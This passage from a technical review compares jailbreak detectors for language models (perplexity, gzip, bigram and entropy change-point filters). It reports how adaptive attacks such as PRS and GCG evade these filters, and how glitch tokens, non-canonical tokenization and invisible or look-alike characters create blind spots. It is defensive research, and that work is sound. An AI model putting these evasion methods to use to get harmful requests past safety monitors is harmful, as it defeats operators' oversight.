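Most of the attacks in the tests so far were not designed to evade the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which detector is in use and looks for text that scores under the threshold and still gets the model to comply. A score is hard to evade if few such texts exist or if finding one takes a lot of computation.

No published experiment appears to have run the same adaptive attack against both gzip and a language model, so the comparison has to rest on arguments about how the scores work and on tests of related scores.

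### Does it help that a compressor has no gradient?

GCG searches efficiently because it uses a neural network's gradient. One calculation estimates how much each possible token replacement would help the attack, so the program can concentrate on the promising ones. An attacker can also use gradients to lower perplexity, since a neural network computes that too. DEFLATE has no gradient. Changing one character either creates a match with earlier text or doesn't, and the attacker has to compress the text again to learn how the change affects the compressed size.

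That is a weak obstacle, because compressing again takes very little computation. Gzip is public and always gives the same output for the same input, so an attacker can test candidates without sending anything to the service. The fastest text classifier that Hurwitz and colleagues report took 0.08 milliseconds per item on one laptop core, or 12,500 items a second. In their adaptive tests, Jain and colleagues allowed the attacker 513,000 model evaluations. Scoring that many candidates with a compressor at this speed would add about 41 seconds.

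#### A search with a gradient that mostly failed

Jain and colleagues tested whether GCG could evade a perplexity filter if its search also minimized perplexity. They increased the weight on perplexity relative to the attack's original objective and measured success on 100 harmful requests. When perplexity had a tenth of the weight, the attacks almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the filter with ten-token windows. At that weight, the suffixes worked only about as well as no suffix, and with more weight on perplexity they did worse.

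Shorter suffixes did better. The next table uses the same weight. Its last column multiplies the other two, which assumes that passing the filter and making the model comply are independent.

| Suffix length | Made the model comply | Passed the windowed filter | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 9% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 5% |

The values in the last column are probably too high, since the suffixes with the lowest perplexity may also be the least effective. A ten-token suffix is also harder to detect whenever it straddles two of the ten-token windows.

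The search performed poorly even though the gradient was available. Jain and colleagues attributed this to the weakness of existing programs for searching over text, and left open whether better ones would appear.

#### A search without a gradient that succeeded

A later study, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, used a stronger search against a score with no gradient. Its filter uses a table of bigrams, or pairs of neighboring tokens, counted in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts and code. To get a token's probability, the filter divides the number of times the token followed the previous one in that text by the number of times the previous one occurred. The researchers add one to every count so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. They also tried longer sequences, but these separated attacks from ordinary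 text less well because many of the longer sequences in ordinary text are missing from the table.

The filter computes perplexity for every run of eight tokens and flags the prompt if any run exceeds 38,276. At this threshold, 99.9% of ordinary text passes. The table is somewhere between a compressor and a neural model, but like gzip, it takes little compute to query and gives no gradient.

The study ran five automated attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests and a system prompt that told the models to be careful. PRS is a random search that doesn't use gradients. To adapt an attack, the researchers made the search reject candidates that the filter would flag. The figures are average success rates over the ten models.

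| Attack | Text it produces | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Gibberish suffix with a fixed template | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | Gibberish suffix | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Readable | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | Readable | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Fairly readable suffix | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints an average of 9% for GCG with the filter, but that is the sum of the ten models' rates. The average is just under 1%.)

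The filter is close to perfect at detecting gibberish from attackers who don't know about it, but it lowers the success of PRS by only seven percentage points when attackers adapt to it. The effect varies a lot between models. Adapting to the filter reduced the success of PRS from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B, where the unadapted search had already settled on fairly common pairs of tokens. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

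The missing gradient evidently didn't protect the bigram filter, and there is no obvious reason why it would protect gzip.

#### What adaptation costs the attacker

The same researchers also adapted PRS to a neural filter, in which Llama 2 7B scored the windows itself. This comparison covers one model and 50 requests, and both thresholds were set to let 99.9% of ordinary prompts pass.

| Filter on Llama 2 7B | Success of PRS | Median computation, in units of 10¹⁶ operations | Relative to no filter |
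|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 | 1 |
| Bigram, adapted attack | 62% | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Neural, adapted attack | 62% | 23.4 | 6.8 |

The neural and bigram filters stopped the same share of attacks, but evading the neural filter took 4.5 times as much computation. The attacker has to run a neural network to check each candidate against it, whereas a bigram check is just a lookup. A compressor, like the bigram filter, would take less computation to evade.

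The extra computation is still small in absolute terms. A recent data-center chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about ten minutes for the neural case and two for the bigram case. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* argues that the neural filter creates a false sense of security for this reason. The filter slows the search, but anyone with more computing power can still find texts that evade it.

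The true success rates may differ even though the measured rates are equal. A rate of 62% is 31 successes in 50 requests, and a sample that small could easily miss a true difference of ten percentage points. The researchers also limited the search against the neural filter to 10,000 steps, while the standard limit for PRS was 100,000. A longer search might have succeeded more often.

An operator could prime a compressor with secret reference text so that an attacker cannot compute the exact score. But the attacker could probably get a similar score by priming the compressor with ordinary prompts from another source, and could leave a margin for error. The bigram study has one comparable result for neural scores, in which every text adapted to the windowed filter also passed a whole-prompt filter with its own threshold.

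### How many texts can pass?

A better argument for language models is that they leave the attacker fewer texts to choose from. The Kraft inequality limits the number of strings with a code length of *L* bits or less to 2^L, because each one contributes at least 2^(−L) to a sum that can't exceed 1.

Suppose a filter accepts 100-character texts that score at or below a limit in bits per character. A limit of 2 bits, about the average for a small language model on short news items, admits at most 2²⁰⁰ strings. A limit of 6 bits, slightly below gzip's average on the same items, admits up to 2⁶⁰⁰. There are about 2⁶⁵⁷ possible strings of 100 keyboard characters. Real thresholds must be higher than these averages to avoid constant false alarms, and priming would lower the limit for gzip, but a large gap between the two methods would remain.

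However, 2²⁰⁰ is about 10⁶⁰, and an attacker needs only one string that works. A search with 513,000 evaluations tests about 2¹⁹ candidates, so it won't run out of permitted texts under either limit. Its success depends on how common working attacks are among the permitted texts and how easily the search can move between them, and the inequality measures neither.

The Kraft inequality also gives only an upper bound on how many strings a filter admits, and that bound can be very loose. The bigram filter's threshold of 38,276 corresponds to 15.2 bits per token. The tokenizer behind the table has 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would need only 15.0 bits. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out the filter admitting every possible string. In practice the filter stopped nearly all unadapted gibberish, because a table built from real text gives rare token pairs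 far less probability than a uniform model would. For PRS suffixes against Llama 2, the median bigram perplexity was about 12 million before adaptation and 36,045 after it, just under the threshold.

Some evidence suggests that shrinking the permitted set helps. When the researchers tightened the bigram filter so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, adapted PRS had trouble getting above a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 60% at the original threshold. But the tighter filter also flags one ordinary prompt in twenty, and it would flag non-English prompts more often. Even the original threshold, which flagged 0.3% of a set of English requests, flagged 38% of them in French translation and 69% in Finnish.

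The more serious problem is that the permitted set always contains hand-written jailbreaks. People have already found these texts, so excluding other texts doesn't help, however many the filter excludes. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* found that perplexity does little better than guessing on some of them. A better language model won't fix this, because it also gives more probability to fluent English.

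In the bigram study, the readable attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, succeeded less often than PRS, but they used Mixtral, a model from 2023, to write their text. Readable attacks can do much better, as TAP did against Gemini 2.0, so the study is only weak evidence that forcing attackers to write fluently makes them less successful.

### Repetition and unusually low scores

Repetitive text looks ordinary by both kinds of score, which is why prompts ending in GCG's twenty exclamation marks had a GPT-2 perplexity below 18. Gzip also compresses those marks well. With DEFLATE's fixed table, it encodes the first in 8 bits and the other nineteen as a single 14-bit reference, using 22 bits instead of 160. That is 1.1 bits per character, as low as a good language model's score for English prose.

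With either program, repeating even meaningless text can lower the average score for a whole prompt. Scoring the prompt in windows limits this effect, because the first copy of a strange passage still scores high in its own window. This doesn't help if the repetition fits inside a single window, as twenty exclamation marks might.

An operator could add a second threshold to flag scores that are too low. This would catch some real attacks, such as the very predictable enciphered requests in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*. It would also flag tables, log files, legal boilerplate, famous quotations, source code with many similar lines, and prompts where a user pastes the same error message five times.

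A low-score alarm does little against an attacker who knows about it, because they can make the text slightly more varied until its score is in the normal range. By the counting argument, blocking every 100-character text below 1 bit per character removes at most 2¹⁰⁰ strings, a negligible part of a permitted set with anywhere near 2²⁰⁰. The alarm is more useful for catching specific known attacks than for reducing the number of possible ones, and a list of known attacks might catch them with fewer mistakes.

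### No adaptive test of a compressor on prompts

No published test appears to have adapted an attack on a language model to evade a compressor-based score. The nearest evidence comes from spam filtering. *Spam Filtering Using Statistical Data Compression Models* (Bratko, Cormack and colleagues, 2006) proposed compression models as spam filters and stressed that a filter faces an adversary who keeps trying to get past it.

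Compression-based spam filters were vulnerable to such an adversary. Researchers could disguise the median spam message by adding text that made it just 11% longer. They didn't have to tailor the added text to each message, because text from the same source helped disguise any spam.

A compression-based spam filter usually has one model for spam and one for legitimate mail, and picks the one that gives the message the shorter code. Each added phrase typical of legitimate mail shifts the total a little, so a small addition can change a close decision. A prompt detector that compares conditional code lengths after known attacks and after ordinary prompts would have the same weakness. A detector that scores short windows and judges the prompt by the worst one would be harder to fool this way, since padding elsewhere doesn't change that window's score.

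The spammer's task is also easier in one respect, because a person reading the message can ignore a few odd words at the end. A language model processes the whole prompt, so added text might stop a delicate adversarial suffix from working. The 11% figure therefore shows that a compressor's score can be easy to shift, but not how often an attack altered this way would still succeed against a chatbot.

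A language model's score is probably harder to evade than gzip's, because it takes more computation to query and fewer texts pass it. The advantage is modest: in the bigram study, evading the language model's score took 4.5 times as much computation, but attackers succeeded equally often against both. It disappears when the attacker writes fluent English, which passes either filter.

### Looking for a lasting change

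Attackers responded to perplexity filters with programs that search for low-perplexity suffixes. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* presents CPD Online, a detector that instead uses changes in entropy, the model's expected surprisal, to locate where the request ends and the suffix begins.

The idea is that a search program needs places where many tokens would be plausible, so it can choose useful ones without making the text look odd. The model's entropy is high in these places. A suffix may therefore have ordinary perplexity while the model's entropy stays above its usual level for many tokens in a row.

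The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Record the entropy at each token of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the developer puts before every conversation. Take the median as the baseline. Take the median distance from that baseline, multiplied by 1.48, as the normal spread.
2. For each token of the user's message, subtract the baseline from the entropy and divide by the spread. The result is positive when the model is more uncertain than usual.
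3. Add this value to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The token after the last reset is the estimated start of the suffix.

Suppose the baseline is 2 bits, the spread is 1 bit and the threshold is 3.

| Token | Entropy in bits | Standardized value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
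| 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The isolated rise at the second token disappears at the next reset. The three modest rises at the end add up and trigger the alarm at the sixth token, with the fourth as the estimated start. Long ordinary text before the suffix can't dilute the score the way it dilutes an average, because the total never goes below zero.

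The method needs no training and no second model, since the model that answers the user computes these probabilities anyway, but it needs enough tokens to accumulate evidence. Alshaalan and Rodrigues illustrate it with a threshold of 43.9. To reach it, entropy one spread above the baseline would have to last for 44 tokens, and a 20-token suffix would have to average 2.2 spreads above the baseline. Short suffixes also did best against windowed perplexity.

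#### Results against perplexity

The test set held 1,012 attacks from five programs: 312 from AdvPrompter, 200 each from GCG, AutoDAN and a relative of AutoDAN, and 100 from BEAST. The researchers matched them with 1,012 ordinary prompts, deliberately chosen to have the same spread of perplexities as the fluent attacks. Half of the ordinary prompts came from a multilingual question set and half from a set of general instructions. Because of this matching, whole-prompt perplexity performed at about chance, with AUCs from 0.46 to 0.51.

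The main comparison was with windowed perplexity, using the best of five window lengths for each model. The F1 score gives equal weight to the share of attacks caught and the share of alarms that are real. With equal numbers of attacks and ordinary prompts, flagging every prompt would give an F1 score of 0.67.

| Model | F1, windowed perplexity | F1, CPD Online | AUC, windowed perplexity | AUC, CPD Online |
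|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

CPD Online does clearly better than windowed perplexity on three of the six models and about the same on the others. It is also better at locating the suffix. On Llama 2 7B, 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks that it detected inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity, partly because a window can begin before the suffix does.

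The remaining 20% of flagged prompts were ordinary ones. Together with the F1 score, this implies that the detector caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real. Ordinary traffic should be easier to classify than this deliberately difficult test set, but an operator still couldn't block prompts based on the detector's alarms.

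Most of the gain comes from adding up evidence over many tokens rather than from using entropy. Replacing entropy with surprisal in the same algorithm raised the F1 score on Llama 2 7B from 0.82 to 0.87. Applying a threshold to single tokens gave 0.73 for surprisal and 0.70 for entropy. The researchers kept entropy for the rest of the paper because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it. For detection alone, a running total of surprisals, which is a code length measured against a baseline, seems the better choice. Nobody appears to have tried this with a compressor, though some compressors compute a code length for each symbol as they go.

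CPD Online's lead over windowed perplexity also depends on having seen the attack before. When the researchers left one family of attacks out when setting the threshold and then tested on that family, the average F1 scores were 0.45 to 0.49 for CPD Online and 0.47 to 0.51 for windowed perplexity. Both are much lower than in the table, partly because each test had far more ordinary prompts than attacks. The result matters in practice because an operator can't include a new attack program when choosing a threshold.

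None of the attacks was designed to evade CPD Online. Some were designed to have low perplexity, and some of the GCG suffixes were designed to fool Llama Guard, a language model from Meta that classifies prompts by their meaning. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that an attacker could search for suffixes that keep entropy steady. If their explanation is right, this should be difficult, because the search could no longer use the places where it has the most options. But perplexity filters also looked hard to evade in 2023, until someone evaded them with a stronger search.

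#### Entropy inside the model

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) convert the state of an intermediate layer into a provisional prediction of the next token, then measure how consistently the entropy of these predictions falls or rises over the prompt. About two thirds of the way through the network, this measure had an average AUC of 0.94 for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and 0.76 for Gemma.

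These high figures don't show that the signal would be hard to evade. The prompts were mostly plain harmful requests rather than attacks generated by a search program, and the study has neither a perplexity baseline nor an adaptive attack. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones written to resemble harmful requests, the average AUC fell to between 0.35 and 0.44, worse than guessing. The measure seems to respond to a request's phrasing, which an attacker can change without any special search.

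### Combining the two scores

Using a compressor and a language model together could catch more attacks than either alone if they miss different ones. Suppose each misses 30% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts, and the system raises an alarm when either score is too high. If their errors are independent, the combination misses 9% of attacks and flags about 2% of ordinary prompts. If they always miss the same attacks, the combination still misses 30%, and it flags more than 1% of ordinary prompts unless both wrongly flag the same ones.

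Evidence suggests that the two kinds of score make errors that are far from independent. Creo and colleagues found a moderate correlation between a compressor's ratio and a language model's surprisal in real conversations. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* reports that bigram and neural perplexity correlate well on ordinary prompts. Both kinds of score also miss fluent jailbreaks, the attacks that matter most, for the same reason, so combining them can't do much to catch those attacks.

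Defenders have a better outlook against gibberish, because a suffix that evades a simple score doesn't automatically evade a neural one. The PRS suffixes that the researchers adapted to the bigram filter had a median perplexity of 56,338 under Llama 2, more than eleven times the threshold of 5,000 used for the neural filter, so most of them would probably have failed a neural check. An attacker who faces both filters has to search for suffixes that pass both.

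Adding a compression filter may not make evasion much harder than it is with the perplexity filter alone. The attacker can run the compression check first, since it takes less compute, and run the language model only on candidates that pass. The compressor also narrows the attacker's options only if it rejects texts that the language model accepts, and there is little reason to expect many such texts among adversarial suffixes.

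A compressor could contribute more if it were primed with known jailbreaks and used to catch copies of them, including fluent ones that perplexity can't detect. The two checks would then have different blind spots, since perplexity flags strange text and the compressor would flag familiar attacks. No published test appears to have measured this combination.

Another option is to pair an anomaly score with a classifier that responds to meaning. Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran CPD Online on every prompt and called Llama Guard only when the entropy score was high enough. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard, compared with 18% for windowed perplexity. Compared with Llama Guard alone, the share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%, but there were also fewer false alarms, so the F1 score stayed about the same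 (0.82, up from 0.81).

This arrangement saves computation but makes evasion easier, because the system blocks a prompt only if both detectors flag it. If an attacker learned to keep prompts below CPD Online's threshold, Llama Guard would never check them.

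## Do glitch tokens and other tokenizer artifacts create blind spots?

Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries so rare in training that the model handles them erratically. They arise because developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, and often use different text for each. A prompt that contains a glitch token can look ordinary by most of the scores above and still produce a strange answer. Re-split words and invisible characters raise a similar problem, because the detector and the model may process different input.

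### How a token goes untrained

The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front, which is a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe finding it while working on something else. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. They sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the center of each. The same few odd strings kept appearing, whatever the cluster was about, and many were close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

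When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". An older GPT-3 model responded to such requests with evasions, insults or a different odd token. Rumbelow and Watkins then had the GPT-3 model repeat every token in the vocabulary, gave ChatGPT the few thousand suspect tokens in lists of 50, and identified 374 problem tokens. They classed about 133 as truly weird. The other 241 were often parts of words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

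*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* tentatively explains glitch tokens by suggesting that the vocabulary came from scraped web content, while OpenAI trained the models on more carefully selected text. In the comments, readers traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, often enough for the tokenizer to give their usernames tokens of their own. Comments containing only a number are obvious candidates for removal from training data, and removing them would have removed the usernames too.

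Word fragments probably become glitch tokens for a different reason. Byte-pair encoding keeps the intermediate steps of its merges as tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rastructure", a glitch token in Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 that the tokenizer needs to build "Infrastructure". The longer token nearly always replaces the shorter one, so the model is rarely trained on the fragment.

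*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) also attributes glitch tokens to too few occurrences in training. By contrast, it attributes clusters of objectionable vocabulary in a small Qwen model to text that occurred too often. A perplexity filter would be unlikely to flag that vocabulary, because frequent text is easy for a model to predict.

### Searching a vocabulary for glitch tokens

Several tools search a model's vocabulary for glitch tokens. They don't scan prompts, but an operator can check prompts against the resulting list.

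*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) identifies possible under-trained tokens by their unusual embeddings, then confirms them by asking the model to repeat them. It found that 0.1% to 1% of a typical vocabulary is severely under-trained. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) identified 7,895 glitch tokens in seven models, whose three tokenizers have 182,517 entries between them. It also introduced GlitchHunter, a tool that relies on glitch tokens having embeddings close to one another. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a classifier on the model's internal activity, and reached an average F1 score of 0.86 on five models.

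*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024 preprint, published at a conference in 2026) prompts the model to repeat a token and measures the entropy of its prediction, which is higher on average for glitch tokens. It then searches neighboring tokens likely to have even higher entropy. Across ten models, an average of 612 of its first 1,000 candidates were real glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo's method found 554 and GlitchHunter only 41, although GlitchHunter had done well in its own developers' tests.

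How common glitch tokens are depends heavily on the definition.

| Study | What counts as a glitch token | Share of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Severely under-trained | 0.1% to 1% |
| Li and colleagues | The model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | 4.3% across three tokenizers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 fails to repeat it | 20% |
| Tang and colleagues | The model fails to repeat it | 6.8% to 9.6% in ten models |
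| Tang and colleagues | The model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | 11.9% to 19.5% in the same models |

The wording of the test also matters. Li and colleagues used a broader definition than Zhang and colleagues but got a lower figure, possibly because they gave the model worked examples and the opening words of the answer. The high figures must include many fragments like "bsite", and some tokens whose only problem is that the model miscounts their letters. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of glitch behavior in two of the newest models, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

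Their own tool, GlitchPatch, repairs glitch tokens without changing the model. For each one, it searches in advance for a sequence of well-trained tokens that spells the same string, and swaps that sequence in whenever the glitch token appears in a prompt. This repaired 85.1% of the glitch tokens in the ten models.

The same study gives the best evidence that glitch tokens matter for safety. Tang and colleagues put a randomly chosen glitch token into each of 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and 23.4% of the answers were unsafe. With GlitchPatch, the figure fell to 6.1%. The requests were worded the same both times, so the difference must come from how the tokenizer split them. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human raters 93% of the time, so the 6.1% is uncertain. But the drop is too large to be judging error alone.

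### One glitch token in an ordinary prompt

In a hypothetical example, a prompt has 20 ordinary tokens that average 4.5 characters and a perplexity of 30. The string " SolidGoldMagikarp", which has 18 characters, is then added to it. Suppose the scoring model has this string as a token in its vocabulary and gives it a surprisal of 15 nats (natural-log units, equal to 21.6 bits), or a probability of about one in 3.3 million.

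| Score | Without the glitch token | With it | Where an alarm might be set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per token | 4.5 | 5.1 | Below 2.7 to 2.9 |
| Perplexity of the whole prompt | 30 | 52 | Above 400 to 1,000 |
| Perplexity of the worst ten-token window | about 30 | 96 | Above 400 to 1,000 |
| Highest surprisal of any one token | under 11 nats (assumed) | 15 nats | Above 12 nats (assumed) |

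The filter that Zychlinski and Kainan propose looks for text that the tokenizer splits into small pieces, which means few characters per token. A long glitch token raises the number of characters per token because the tokenizer keeps it whole.

Gzip has no vocabulary, so it processes the string as 18 more characters. All but the space and three capitals are lowercase letters, which should take about as many bits each as the rest of the prompt. Priming gzip with ordinary prompts would help only a little, because it would find few matches for any unfamiliar name, not just this username.

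The perplexity filters miss the token because they average over the surrounding text. The ten-token window would reach a perplexity of 200, which all of Alon and Kamfonas's working suffixes exceeded, only if the token's surprisal were more than 22 nats. The whole prompt would need four such tokens to pass 200 and nine to pass 1,000.

A limit on the surprisal of single tokens would catch it. So would the version that subtracts the model's entropy, unless the model was very uncertain at that point. If the entropy just before the token is 4.9 bits, the adjusted value with GPT-2's vocabulary is (21.6 − 4.9) ÷ 15.6 = 1.07, while ordinary tokens score near 0. Both methods could also flag rare names and typing errors.

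The method that labels individual tokens can miss the glitch token. With the penalties from the earlier example (10 bits for each adversarial token and 6 for each change of label), marking a glitch token in the middle of the prompt as adversarial adds 22 bits, because the label changes twice. Labeling it ordinary adds only 21.6 bits, so the method misses it. If the token is at the end of the prompt, the label changes only once, so marking it adds 16 bits and the method detects it.

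#### Is 15 nats realistic?

There is good reason to expect high surprisal from glitch tokens, because surprisal depends on the probability the model assigns to a token as output. As one commenter on the original post explained, a model learns almost nothing about a rare token as input, but it does learn during training never to predict that token as output.

Tang and colleagues' measurements allow a rough check. They had GPT-5.6 write passages of about 200 tokens, each containing one glitch token, and computed the total surprisal per byte before and after a repair that replaced the glitch token with other tokens. The repair lowered surprisal by 8.4% on average, equivalent to the surprisal of 17 average tokens. Some of this reduction came from the text that followed, because the next 32 tokens became 3.8% more predictable. Even if that benefit lasted to the end of the passage, the surprisal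 of the glitch token itself must have exceeded that of its replacements by roughly the amount in ten average tokens. If the passages had a perplexity of 5, which is plausible for text written by a model, the difference is about 16 nats.

Given the 3.8% figure, a glitch token seems to make the text after it only slightly harder to predict. CPD Online, which looks for a lasting rise in entropy, would therefore probably have little to detect.

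Longer strings of rare tokens should be much easier to catch. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) found that meaningless token sequences that act as natural backdoors have higher perplexity than ordinary prompts, by an even wider margin than adversarial suffixes do. The paper interprets this as a sign that the sequences combine rare or unused tokens, and suggests building a detector on the gap. Every token in these sequences can be surprising, which makes the average high, so the result is little evidence about whether perplexity would catch a single glitch token in a fluent request.

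#### Using a list instead

Once an operator has searched the vocabulary for glitch tokens, a simple lookup can find them in a prompt without an anomaly score. But blocking every prompt that contains one would be a mistake. Tang and colleagues found at least one glitch token in 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks, and in 7.6% of the programming questions. Those would be the false-positive rates on such text.

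Replacing the tokens does much less damage. GlitchPatch changed the tokens in 489 benchmark questions, but this changed the result for only seven of them, five for the better. It slowed the models by less than 0.1% on average. A shorter list of only the severely under-trained tokens might work as an alarm, but nobody appears to have measured its false-positive rate.

### When the scoring model has a different vocabulary

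Even a limit on single-token surprisal fails if the scoring model splits the string differently. For example, its tokenizer might have no entry for the username and split it into five familiar pieces with a total surprisal of 20 nats. The whole prompt would then have a perplexity of 34, the worst ten-token window would have a perplexity of about 40, and no single piece would need to stand out, but the model that answers the user would still receive the glitch token.

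This mismatch is common because a small scoring model takes less computation and often comes from another developer. The bigram filter in the previous section, for example, used one table with a 32,000-token vocabulary for all ten target models, including Llama 3.1, whose vocabulary has 128,256 entries. The mismatch can also cause false alarms. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, the detector could flag an innocent mention of an old Reddit username that the target model handles well.

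Models that share a tokenizer can still have different glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2. Tang and colleagues found 22,026 glitch tokens in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 15,878 in the 70-billion-parameter version, which has the same vocabulary. So the safest choice is to compute surprisal with the target model itself, as the windowed filter's developers did in their tests.

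Small changes to the text can matter as much as the choice of model. Li and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model two questions about the game studio Nitrome that differed only by a space, which is one byte of gzip's input. With a space before the name, the tokenizer split it into "Nit" and "rome", and the model gave a sensible answer. Without the space, "TheNitrome" became a single token, and the model's answer was about curry dishes.

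### One string, many token sequences

A vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same text into tokens. The word "cat" can be one token, "c" and "at", or three single-letter tokens, and the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. The tokenizer always produces the same split for a given text, called the canonical tokenization, and models train almost entirely on canonical tokenizations.

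Models still cope well when text is split into tokens in unusual ways. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks with the text split at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
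| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

A request split into unusual tokens still conveys its meaning to the model, and Zheng and colleagues cite separate work in which such splits led models to give unsafe answers. A detector that reads text can't detect the re-splitting, because the text hasn't changed. Gzip compresses the same bytes, and a separate scoring model uses its own tokenizer, which produces the canonical tokens.

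Few users could exploit this, because someone who sends text to a chatbot can't choose how the service's tokenizer splits it. They would need an interface that accepts token IDs directly or their own copy of the model, which would run without the service's detector. Unusual splits can also occur by accident when software tokenizes parts of a prompt separately and then joins them.

A detector that receives the actual tokens can spot re-split words more easily, because single-character splits lower characters per token to 1, far below any threshold. Perplexity would probably rise too, but it might not distinguish re-split words from spelling mistakes. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to tell the two apart, the chat version was right 55.8% of the time and the version without chat training 48.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

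Non-canonical tokenization can also be detected exactly, without a threshold, by turning the tokens back into text, tokenizing that text again and comparing the result with the original tokens. Any difference means the original wasn't canonical. Wu and colleagues use a similar round trip to exclude vocabulary entries that ordinary text can never produce. An operator who also uses GlitchPatch has to run the test first, because GlitchPatch's repair inserts non-canonical tokens.

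### Invisible and look-alike characters

Two prompts can look the same to a person but differ in their bytes and tokens. This is possible because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters and letters from different alphabets that look alike. For example, the Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin "a", but in UTF-8, the usual way to store Unicode, the Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and the Latin one takes one. A zero-width space, which is invisible, takes three.

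Rumbelow and Watkins's list of 141 candidate glitch tokens includes control characters and a zero-width space. Land and Bartolo also report invisible characters and incomplete pieces of UTF-8 characters among under-trained tokens.

Replacing a letter with a look-alike usually makes the tokenizer split a familiar word into fragments. If each replacement turns a one-token word into three tokens, changing two words in the 20-token prompt lowers characters per token from 4.5 to 3.75, which is not low enough to be flagged. It takes seven altered words to lower it to 2.6, below all four of Zychlinski and Kainan's thresholds. Their tests included digits in place of letters, but not look-alike letters. Perplexity measured over short windows should be more sensitive, since a fragment in the middle of a sentence is hard to predict.

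The changes are visible in the bytes, but gzip's compression ratio detects them poorly. A repeated three-byte character compresses well, and so does a message hidden in invisible "tag" characters, which take four bytes each and mostly share the first three, so both can lower the ratio. A compressor primed with English prompts would work better because English rarely uses these bytes.

Searching directly for invisible characters, or for words that mix alphabets, is simpler than scoring the prompt. The search needs exceptions, since invisible characters also appear in some emoji and in ordinary Persian spelling.

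Many services also normalize text by converting equivalent characters to a standard form. This turns wide or decorative letters into plain ones, but it leaves Cyrillic letters and zero-width spaces unchanged unless the service adds rules for them. If the service cleans the text before it reaches either the detector or the model, the artifact is gone. If it cleans only the detector's copy, the detector scores harmless text while the model receives the original. Some tokenizers normalize text internally, so this mismatch can happen unintentionally when the scoring model comes from another developer.

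### Which detectors miss which artifacts

No published study appears to have tested a compressor, characters per token or a perplexity filter on prompts containing a single glitch token. In the table, E marks cells based on an experiment, and R marks cells based on reasoning from how the scores work. The only E is the perplexity gap in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the scoring model is the same as the target model, and both receive the same text.

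| Artifact | Gzip ratio | Characters per token | Whole-prompt perplexity | Ten-token windows | Single-token limit |
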